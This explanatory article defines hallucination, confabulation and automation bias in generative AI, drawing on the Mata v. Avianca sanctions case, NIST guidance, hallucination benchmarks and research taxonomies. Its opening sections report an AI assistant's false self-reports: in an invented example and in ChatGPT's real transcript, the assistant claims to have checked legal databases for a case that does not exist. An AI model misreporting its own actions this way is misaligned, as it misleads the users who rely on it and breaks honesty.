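# Hallucination, confabulation and automation bias in generative AI: what each term means and which safeguard each failure needs

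## What do hallucination, confabulation and automation bias mean in plain words?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound from patterns in their training data. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true, and people act on it. Three terms describe what can go wrong. *Hallucination* is the common name for false or unsupported content that a system presents as fact. *Confabulation*, a term borrowed from medicine, sometimes means the same thing and sometimes something narrower. *Automation bias* is the user's tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. Writers on AI often conflate the terms, partly because the best-known accidents involved several of these failures at once.

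An invented example shows how the three terms differ. A lawyer asks an AI assistant to draft a memo on whether a client can still sue a freight company over a lost shipment. The draft cites *Harrow v. Pine Freight*, a decision that favours the client on the disputed point, but no court ever decided such a case. When the lawyer asks whether the case is real, the assistant replies that it looked the case up in a legal database. It has no connection to that database and ran no search. The lawyer is reassured and files the memo without opening any of the decisions it cites.

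The made-up case is a **hallucination**, output that presents false or unsupported content as true. The reply about the database is a **false self-report**, an untrue statement by a model about its own reasoning, sources or actions. Filing the memo unchecked is **automation bias**, which means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and checking it less than the situation requires.

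A false self-report is also a hallucination in the broad sense, because it is false content that a system presents as true. It deserves its own name because detecting it takes different evidence. A reader can search a law library to find out that *Harrow* does not exist, but can find out that the assistant never ran the search only from a record of its actions.

These definitions are close to published ones. The glossary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system generates and presents as factual, and automation bias as people's tendency to rely on automated systems "without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs".

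Confabulation is harder to define because it has several meanings. In its plain sense, it is a false account that fills a gap without intent to deceive, which is roughly how clinicians use the word for patients with damaged memories. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guidance on generative AI, uses it as the official term for what most people call hallucination, and includes invented logic or citations that a system offers to justify an answer. By that definition, *Harrow* is a confabulation, and the reply about the database probably is too. Other researchers use the word only for particular kinds of wrong answer, so readers learn little from it unless the writer says which sense is meant.

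### Output and reliance

Hallucination and false self-report are properties of output, so they can occur even when nobody reads it. If nobody had opened the assistant's memo, *Harrow* would still be missing from every law report, and the claim about the database would still conflict with the record of what the assistant did. Automation bias is a property of how someone relies on the output, so identifying it requires examining how much weight the lawyer gave the draft, what she checked, and what her job required her to check.

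So the two kinds of failure can occur separately. A lawyer who searches for *Harrow*, fails to find it and strikes it out has encountered a hallucination but shown no automation bias. Automation bias can also occur without a hallucination. Suppose she asks the assistant to summarize a long letter from the freight company. Every sentence of the summary is accurate, but it leaves out a warning on page nine that the client's right to claim lapses on Friday. If she misses the deadline because the summary didn't mention it, she has made an **omission error**, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Filing the memo with the invented case was a **commission error**, which means acting on wrong automated advice.

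Omissions similar to the missing warning occur in real legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments that earlier filings had made. Such a brief can cite only real cases and look like ordinary legal writing, so a reader would have to know the earlier filings to notice what was missing.

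The words "than the situation calls for" matter because some trust is reasonable, such as trusting a pocket calculator with a sum. How much checking a situation demands depends on the stakes, the system's reliability and the user's duties. Those duties are unusually clear in American litigation, where the federal rules make lawyers answerable for the accuracy of what they file. In most other work the standard is vaguer, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given act of trust was a bias or a sensible way to save time.

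### A real memo

The invented memo has a well-known counterpart. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions no court had issued. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done the research with ChatGPT. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) examines one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in detail. Its citation was well formed but belonged to a different case, and its docket number belonged to yet another. The fake decision named three real appeals judges as its panel, but one of them sat on a different court.

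ChatGPT also produced a false self-report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes part of a ChatGPT transcript that the lawyer submitted. When asked about its source for *Varghese*, ChatGPT generated an apology and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. The case did not exist, so no check could have found it there.

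Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. He supposed that ChatGPT had got the case from somewhere and that it was perhaps unpublished or hard to access. Castel noted that the testimony leaves open whether this search came before the original brief or only before a later affidavit. Schwartz had evidence against ChatGPT's output and gave the output more weight, which fits the definition of automation bias better than plain laziness would.

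Automation bias fits other parts of the affair less well. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, read it for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases. He was trusting Schwartz, whom he had known for more than twenty-five years, rather than a machine. Automation bias can explain the original mistake, but it hardly explains why Mata's lawyers stood by the decisions for more than two months after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate them. Castel found that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith.

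The penalty was $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions about material that AI systems made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains the database. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put his total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks reports. The numbers have been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

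He may well be right about the cause, but the count alone cannot show it. A case normally enters the database only when a system invents something, a person files it, and a court finds that it was invented. An invented citation never appears if a lawyer deletes it or if nobody notices it. The count would fall if models improved, but it would also fall if lawyers used the same models more carefully.

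### What a language model does with a question

The assistant in the example produced *Harrow* using a language model, which generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

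The same question can therefore get different answers. Suppose someone asks for the year of an obscure decision, and the model puts a probability of 0.40 on 2009, 0.35 on 2011 and 0.25 on 2013. Each run gives one of these years in an equally confident sentence. The chance that two runs agree is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345, so asking again gives a different year about two times in three. If the model instead puts 0.97 on 2009, nearly every run gives 2009, which may still be wrong. Operators can also set the software to take the most probable token every time, which makes the answers more repeatable but no more accurate.

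This loop has no step for looking anything up. The text it produces is very often accurate, but NIST describes false output as a natural result of how generative models work. A legal citation has a rigid form (names, volume, reporter, page, court, year), and a model that has learned the form can fill every slot with something plausible. It can also produce the sentence "I looked the case up" whether or not any software has sent a search query and received results.

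The model draws on its training and its prompt. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers using an enormous amount of text. Afterwards the model retains traces of that text, some stronger than others, but has no collection of documents to look things up in. The **prompt** is the text the model receives for the task at hand: the question, any instructions, and any documents the user or the software adds.

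A **factuality error** is output that conflicts with facts about the world. A **faithfulness error** is output that conflicts with the source documents or instructions in the prompt, or that they do not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the unsupported kind with a summary of a news text about COVID-19 vaccines. The summary adds that China has already started clinical trials, but the news text does not mention China. The addition might be true, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what the text contains.

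**Grounding** means giving the model documents or search results that it is meant to answer from. In a common form, retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a connector that lets AI assistants search real court decisions. With such a connector, the assistant in the example would have had real cases to draw on, though it could still have misdescribed them.

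A model can also decline to answer or output "I don't know", which researchers call **abstention**. It can produce "I found no decision on this point" like any other string of tokens, if training has made it probable enough. That was the right answer to the lawyer's request if no real case supported the client.

### The borrowed word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice while awake when nobody has spoken. Ji and colleagues quote Blom's definition of it as a percept "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world". They explain that the term was borrowed for AI because hallucinated text reads naturally and is hard to spot at first glance, much as a psychiatric hallucination feels real and is hard to tell from other perceptions.

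The likeness is genuine, but the voice seems real to the patient who hears it, while the case in *Harrow* seems real to the lawyer. When we call the case a hallucination, we assume that things can seem real to the assistant too. NIST records a related objection from commenters, that the term attributes human characteristics to software.

The word "hallucination" also suggests a temporary lapse in a system that otherwise perceives the world correctly. But a language model that answers from training alone isn't perceiving the courts even when it names a real case. It produces *Harrow* and a genuine precedent by the same process, so nothing need have malfunctioned. Someone who pictures a malfunction may expect garbling or hesitation to mark the bad passage, but *Harrow* came with no such sign. The term is too well established to drop, and it does little harm if readers take it as a label for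 the output rather than an explanation of what happened inside the model.

### What the labels are for

A check that catches one of these failures can be useless against another. Free Law Project's free Citation Lookup tool finds the case a citation refers to, if one exists. It would have exposed *Harrow* in seconds. It doesn't check whether a real case supports the point a brief cites it for. As Hicks writes, someone has to read the case carefully to determine that. The tool also can't find a missing argument, which takes a lawyer who knows the client and the client's case.

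A record of the assistant's searches would have exposed the false self-report. But even if the record had shown a search, it would not have shown that the assistant described the results correctly. Asking the assistant for confirmation, as the lawyer in the example did, only produces more output from the system in doubt.

All of these checks also depend on someone using them and believing the result. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. When *Varghese* did not turn up, he concluded that the case was hard to find. A better lookup tool would have given him the same negative result, and he already had an explanation for it.

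## What counts as a hallucination, and is it the right word?

An invented court decision such as *Harrow* is a hallucination by most definitions. Researchers disagree about many less obvious cases, partly because the word has changed its meaning twice since it entered computing and the earlier meanings are still sometimes used. As a result, two people who count the same model's errors under different definitions can report very different rates.

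### From image detail to chatbot errors

In computer vision, "hallucination" first described something useful. Ji and colleagues trace the term to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, who used it in 2000 for adding detail to low-resolution images. Software can't recover facial detail that a camera never recorded, but it can generate likely pixels based on how other faces look, and the result may be more useful than the blurry original.

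Later vision researchers used the word for a mistake in which a captioning or detection system reports an object that is not in the picture. Researchers working on text adopted this second sense. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, quote a 2017 study of machine translation in which the output was often "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input".

Translation and summarization systems work from a source text, so a grader can compare their output with it. Joshua Maynez and colleagues relied on that comparison in their 2020 study of summarization, and Ji and colleagues adopted much of their vocabulary two years later. In this sense, a hallucination is output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, whether or not it is true. Ji and colleagues count it as a form of hallucination when a model reproduces somebody's real phone number from its training data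 and the number does not appear in the source, even if the number is correct.

A chatbot often has no source text, only a question such as when a treaty came into force. Ji and colleagues noted that research on question answering, then at an early stage, mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source. By that standard, "unfaithful to the source" means "false", which is roughly what the public now means by "hallucination".

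The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread this third sense. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before that date. Afterwards, writers in medicine, law and other fields supplied their own, usually to fit the problems they had met. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published up to October 2023, collected 333 definitions and found no agreement on what characterizes a hallucination. Even within machine translation, one group of researchers described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated. These descriptions cover different failures, since a translation that drops half a sentence is inadequate but still related to the original.

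### Contradicting the source, adding to it, and being wrong

Summarization researchers sorted hallucinations by their relation to the source text. An **intrinsic hallucination** contradicts the source, while an **extrinsic hallucination** adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In an intrinsic example from Ji and colleagues, the source reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021.

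Now suppose the summary gets the year right but adds that the 2014 outbreak struck West Africa. That is true, but the passage does not mention West Africa, so the addition is an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can be helpful background, but most researchers are wary of them because nobody can verify them from the source. How much a developer should tolerate depends on the task. Ji and colleagues put the tolerance very low for summaries and for text written from tables of data. It is higher for open-ended conversation because developers also want the system to be engaging.

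The terms factuality error and faithfulness error draw a different distinction. A factuality error is wrong about the world, while a faithfulness error departs from the source. The year 2021 is both, and the remark about West Africa is only a faithfulness error. If the passage had wrongly put the approval in 2017 and the summary had repeated that date, the date would be only a factuality error, and checking the summary against its source would not catch it.

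The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination doesn't apply when a chatbot answers from training alone, because there is no source to contradict or add to. This is one reason later surveys moved to the categories of factuality and faithfulness. Some taxonomies also include output that contradicts itself. If one answer gives two dates for the same treaty, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without looking anything up.

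The meanings of these terms are not entirely stable. Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers take the source document as the "fact" in "factuality", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. In 2022 Meng Cao and colleagues published a summarization paper titled *Hallucinated but Factual!* The title describes a familiar case, like the West Africa remark, to readers who think of hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source, but it is a contradiction to those who learned the word from news about chatbots.

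### What researchers say they are counting

Several groups have studied how their colleagues use the word "hallucination". Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers on language processing, surveyed 171 practitioners, and found little agreement on what it means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found a steady fall since 2021 in the proportion of papers that define the term. One would hope for more definitions as a field matures, but the decline may only mean that authors had come to assume everyone knew what the word meant.

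Kim and colleagues carried out an audit of their own. They took every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 papers in all, and classified the definition each one used:

| Definition of hallucination | Share of the 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factually incorrect output, however confident | 40% |
| Confident or plausible factual error | 35% |
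| Output unfaithful to a given document or context | 21% |
| Output that is logically inconsistent within one response | 4% |

About a fifth of recent papers thus still use the older sense, unfaithfulness to a source. Definitions differ more over whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Suppose a model answers a question about a date with "I'm not sure, but maybe 2011", and the right year is 2009. This is a hallucination under the most common definition but not under the second, because the answer expresses uncertainty.

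Kim and colleagues favour the narrower definition for two reasons. Current models write fluently almost all the time, so fluency no longer separates one kind of output from another. A wrong answer given without warning is also more dangerous, because the reader has no cue to check it. They treat expressed uncertainty, which covers hedged answers and abstention, as a separate category.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, before telling them about the proposed taxonomy. Of the 24, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and the question is easy to agree with. Still, the gap between 23 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the audit, in which only 23% of papers treated detecting hallucinations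 and estimating uncertainty as distinct tasks.

When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 of the 24 authors chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has. Few chose the type of task. Most would therefore like to sort errors by cause, whereas the intrinsic and extrinsic labels sort them by how the output compares with a document. Causes are harder to observe, but Kim and colleagues try to identify them by rewording the question to see whether the right answer appears.

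Under their definition, an answer is "confident" if it contains no explicit expression of uncertainty. In the previous section's example, a model put a probability of only 0.40 on the year it gave, yet its answer would count as confident if it came without a hedge. This definition is defensible if the concern is what the reader sees, but it means that a model can make a confident error without strongly favouring the wrong answer.

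Researchers still test automatic methods of detecting hallucinations against the judgments of human graders. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used human graders and found that these too varied substantially in definitions, terminology and procedure. An automatic detector that agrees well with the graders in one study may therefore agree poorly with those in another, even if both sets of graders did careful work.

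### How the definition changes the number

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 factual questions. Model A gets 600 right and 240 wrong, and abstains on the remaining 160. Model B never abstains, and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Any row of this table could appear in print as a "hallucination rate":

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 240 / 1,000 = 24% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
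| Questions attempted | 240 / 840 = 28.6% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 240 / 400 = 60% | 300 / 300 = 100% |

The two models give wrong answers in almost the same share of their attempts. B looks far worse when wrong answers are measured as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, even though it got 100 more questions right. This second measure excludes correct answers, so a model that never abstains will score 100% whether it makes 300 mistakes or 10, while a useless model that abstains on every question will score zero.

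The share of all questions that a model answers falsely shows a user how often to expect a false answer. Once she has an answer, the share of attempted answers that are false is a better guide to how far she should trust it. Among questions the model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers falsely rather than abstaining is of most interest to developers. If a model reliably abstains in such cases, a developer can send those questions to a search tool.

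The definition of hallucination also affects the numerator of the rate. If 40 of A's 240 wrong answers came with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", a researcher who counts only confident errors would report 200 hallucinations, or 20% of all questions, while one who counts every error would report 24%. A researcher who defines hallucination as unfaithfulness to a document could not give a rate, because neither model was given a document.

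### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a hallucination rate that uses the last of these denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind it. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The model gets no documents or search tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

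A second model then grades each response. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model cannot be certain without a reliable table counts as not attempted. The rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

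Model A's 60% and Model B's 100% are rates of exactly this kind, in the simple case where no answer is partially correct.

In late 2026 the leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% at maximum effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. The company's running results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, still lists Argon at 4%, along with Carbon at medium effort. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, which shows that a low rate doesn't prove wide knowledge.

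Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of its statements are false. Artificial Analysis also made the test deliberately hard and ran it without the search tools that many users have.

Claude Fable 5.2's results show how misleading the hallucination rate can be by itself. At maximum effort, the model answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. Artificial Analysis calculates the net score by adding one point for each correct answer, subtracting one for each incorrect answer, and scaling the total to a range from −100 to 100. The gap between 79 and 67 therefore means that about 12% of the questions were answered incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% that were not answered correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, though it could be anywhere from about 51% to 63% because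 the published figures are rounded. The model that does best on the test overall thus has a rate close to Astra's.

The scores from the launch in 2025 show the same thing. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5 then shared the top accuracy of 39% and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That means it answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly, against about 12 for Fable 5.2 now. The hallucination rate fell much less than the number of wrong answers because Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version. Net scores from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

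The net score also depends on a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. With a penalty of one point, Model B would score higher than Model A, 40 to 36, despite its 100% hallucination rate. With a penalty of *k* points, A's total over 1,000 questions is 600 − 240*k* and B's is 700 − 300*k*, so the two are equal when *k* is 5/3. B is the better choice for someone who loses less than 5/3 as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, and A is better for someone who loses more. A is probably better for a lawyer who faces sanctions for citing a case that does not exist, and B for a person settling a bet over dinner.

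Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. That description is reasonable but goes slightly beyond what the grading shows, which is only that an answer is wrong. If a false claim appeared often in the training data, a model may strongly favour that claim as its answer, and "guess" is then a poor description.

### Objections to the word

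The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and a co-author objected to the term "hallucination" in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to a summary by Maleki and colleagues, they make the familiar point that AI does not perceive anything, and add that its errors come from data and prompts rather than from the absence of a stimulus. They also argue that the word links a software fault to a symptom of mental illness, schizophrenia in particular, and may undermine efforts to reduce stigma.

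The point about perception is sound for a model that handles only text, but weaker for one that takes images. A system that describes a dog in a photograph of an empty street has reported something that isn't in its input, which is at least closer to what a clinician means by "hallucination". The point about stigma does not depend on how good the comparison is, because even an apt comparison can hurt patients. Whether this one does is an empirical question. Renaming would also need some care because, as Maleki and colleagues observe, two of the proposed replacements, "confabulation" and "delusion", are themselves connected to mental health conditions.

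Another complaint is that the word excuses developers. People don't choose to hallucinate, so the metaphor can make false output sound like something that happens to the model, when it is a defect in a product that a developer chose to sell. The AA-Omniscience figures lend this some support. Every model in the test is told to abstain when unsure, yet the rates run from 4% to 59% among the leading models alone. How often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining must therefore depend a good deal on how its developer trained and configured it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the company's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations.

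"Fabrication" has the most support among the alternatives. About 40% of the practitioners in Venkit's survey preferred it, and Maleki and colleagues think it captures many of the same cases without the negative connotations. The word fits *Harrow* very well but the Ebola summary less well, because changing 2019 to 2021 looks more like a slip than an invention. In scientific misconduct cases it also implies intent, so it may again attribute to AI the human qualities that critics of "hallucination" wanted to avoid.

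The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a more radical proposal in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without caring whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. They argue that "hallucination" misdescribes a chatbot's errors as misperceptions, because its developers designed it to produce text that looks like human writing, with no concern for truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. In their view ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, so their argument does not depend on whether a chatbot has intentions.

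Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account emphasizes how the text is produced, so it applies to true output as much as to false. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, a separate term is still needed for the answers that need correcting. The training of newer models also gives some reason to doubt that they are indifferent to truth. Argon rarely gives a wrong answer where it could have abstained, which is not how one expects a bullshitter to behave. They could reply that an abstention is also just text that training made probable. That may be so, but then "indifferent to truth" describes how the system works internally and gives a user little idea of how often its answers will be wrong.

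The case for keeping "hallucination" is that people already know the word and it names a real phenomenon. Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for "hallucinate" in 2023. Kim and colleagues considered the alternatives and kept the old word as a cover term, with stricter limits and named subtypes. They would have had to set limits and name subtypes for a new term too. If Model A's developer had announced a "fabrication rate" of 24%, a customer would still have to ask what it was a percentage of and whether hedged answers counted.

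## Why do researchers use "confabulation" in conflicting ways?

Many writers who dislike the word "hallucination" use "confabulation" instead. But AI researchers apply it to different sets of wrong answers, so the same answer can be a confabulation in one paper and not in another. Much of the conflict comes from the clinical concept, which combines a behaviour (giving a false account without meaning to deceive) with a presumed cause (a gap in memory). NIST's definition keeps only the behaviour. Two groups of researchers tried to keep the cause as well, but they chose different evidence for it.

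### The clinical concept

A patient who confabulates produces a false memory without intending to deceive anyone. The usual causes are dementia and brain damage, including Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been in hospital for a month may say he spent yesterday at work. His account is usually coherent and often includes real events from other times in his life. He tends to stay confident in it even when a doctor shows him evidence against it.

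Clinicians separate provoked from spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a reply to a question, and memory tests often prompt one. Spontaneous confabulations are rarer and come without any cue, and some patients act on them, for instance by setting off for a job they left years ago. AI researchers still cite N. Berlyne's 1972 paper on confabulation in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) cites it for the provoked kind, in which someone who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway.

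That description fits a chatbot well. Korsakoff's patients confabulate when the right answer would have been "I don't know", and a model that names a non-existent court decision makes the same mistake. Patients also build false memories out of real ones, much as ChatGPT's *Varghese* decision combined real judges with another case's citation. A chatbot's ordinary errors involve no intent to deceive either, but this is weak support for the comparison because the same is true of any faulty instrument.

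Other features of clinical confabulation fit language models poorly. Patients mostly confabulate about their own lives, whereas a model that misstates the function of a protein has no lived past to misremember. The nearest equivalent is a false self-report, such as claiming to have run a search when it didn't. A patient's confabulation is also a sign of damage to a memory that once worked, while a model produces true and false answers in the same way. A language model generates nothing until it receives some text, so it has no close counterpart to spontaneous confabulation, though it can add false details that nobody asked for.

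Clinicians disagree about why patients confabulate. Some think patients retrieve the wrong memory, others that they fail to check a memory after retrieving it, and others that they lose track of when things happened. So AI researchers who borrow the word have no settled explanation to rely on, and have to decide which features of clinical confabulation matter.

### NIST: any confident falsehood

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. Its fuller description adds output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. The definition therefore covers factuality errors, faithfulness errors and self-contradictions. It arguably even covers the true remark about West Africa in the summary of the Ebola report, because the remark goes beyond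 the text the model had to summarize.

This definition applies regardless of why the error occurred or whether it would happen again. That makes sense in guidance for organizations that manage risks. One of NIST's examples is a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is no better off if the model would have summarized the records correctly on another run.

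In this sense, "confabulation" conveys no more than "hallucination" does. The reason for preferring it is also rather weak. NIST's footnote about attributing human characteristics to software mentions "hallucination" and "fabrication" but not "confabulation", even though human patients confabulate.

### Farquhar and colleagues: wrong and arbitrary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" much more narrowly in their *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software randomly picks.

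Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. A user who asks once sees a single confident answer and cannot know that another run would have given the other.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude several other kinds of error from confabulation: consistent errors learned from common misconceptions in the training data, false statements a model makes because training rewarded them, and systematic failures at some kind of reasoning. They think these errors look similar to confabulations but have different causes, and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful. Their detection method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated runs,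 so it cannot detect an error that is the same every time.

The plain name for what they describe is an **arbitrary error**, a wrong answer that changes when someone asks the same question again. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) still uses "confabulation" in much the same way, for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated runs.

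### Kim and colleagues: wrong under every test

Kim and colleagues published their definition two years after the *Nature* paper. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, but the two definitions cover different errors. In the later paper, a confabulation is an error that persists however the question is asked.

The test starts from the original prompt, *c*₀, and a finite set *V* of other conditions. Each condition combines a rewording of the question, an instruction and a sampling setting, and none may add a hint. The response *r*(*c*) to each condition is either correct, an expression of uncertainty or a confident wrong answer. Every question then gets exactly one label for a given model, where *c* ranges over *c*₀ and all of *V*:

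| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| No hallucination | *r*(*c*₀) is correct |
| Semantic illusion | *r*(*c*₀) is not correct, but *r*(*c*) is correct for some *c* |
| Expressed uncertainty | *r*(*c*) is correct for no *c*, and expresses uncertainty for some *c* |
| Confabulation | *r*(*c*) is a confident wrong answer for every *c* |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues think that a model similarly fails to apply knowledge it has when it gets a question wrong in one form and right in another.

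Their full test used 30 rewordings, three instructions that asked for a short answer, and five sampling settings, or about 450 combinations. A single correct answer among them rules out confabulation. Enlarging *V* can therefore change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because the earlier correct answer still counts. For this reason, Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on what the model cannot be brought to answer correctly, and describe the labels as diagnostics rather than fixed properties of a model.

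If the right answer has a 1% chance of appearing under each condition, and the conditions are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* conditions is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten conditions, so the question will probably count as a confabulation, but only about 1% for 450. In practice the labels settle much faster. Those from about ten rewordings already agree well with those from all 30, although this result covers only small models answering trivia questions.

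The choice of instructions matters more than the number of rewordings. With ten variants per question, 36% of the questions that the models initially failed counted as confabulations, 62% as semantic illusions and 2% as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. So most of the "confabulations" under the original instructions were questions on which the models would express uncertainty when told to.

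The labels describe what a model can do with a question across many conditions, so they can misdescribe the one answer a user saw. If a model gives a user a confident wrong answer but replies "I don't know" under one of the test conditions, and no condition produces the right answer, the question counts as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination. A model that abstains on the original prompt but answers a rewording correctly gets the label "semantic illusion", which is supposed to be a kind of hallucination, even though it told the user nothing false.

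A plain name for a confabulation in this sense is a **persistent error**. The model confidently fails to give the right answer under any tested rewording or sampling setting, although its wrong answer may change.

### Three cases

The sotorasib question is one of three cases that separate the definitions. Another is a misconception that a model repeats on every run. The third is a set of answers that vary between runs and are all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids (fats and related molecules). The model first answered that the protein inhibits a signalling pathway that regulates cell growth. In further runs, it answered that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, that it suppresses the exchange of genetic material between chromosomes, and that it promotes the breakdown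 of lipids in the liver. The last answer concerns lipids, but none of the four matches the reference answer.

| What the model does | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer on some runs and a wrong one on others (sotorasib) | Confabulation when wrong | Confabulation when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Gives the same wrong answer every time | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
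| Gives a different wrong answer each time (STARD10) | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The table applies when the model's answers are all confident and its answer to the original prompt is wrong. The last column also requires that nobody finds a rewording that produces the right answer. The published STARD10 answers all come from one wording, so a paraphrase might have produced the right function, which would make the case a semantic illusion.

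Of the two narrow definitions, Farquhar and colleagues' looks at whether the answer varies, and Kim and colleagues' looks at whether it is ever right. These are separate questions because an answer can vary and still be wrong every time, as in the STARD10 example. The definitions are therefore not opposites, even though one seems to cover inconsistent errors and the other consistent ones.

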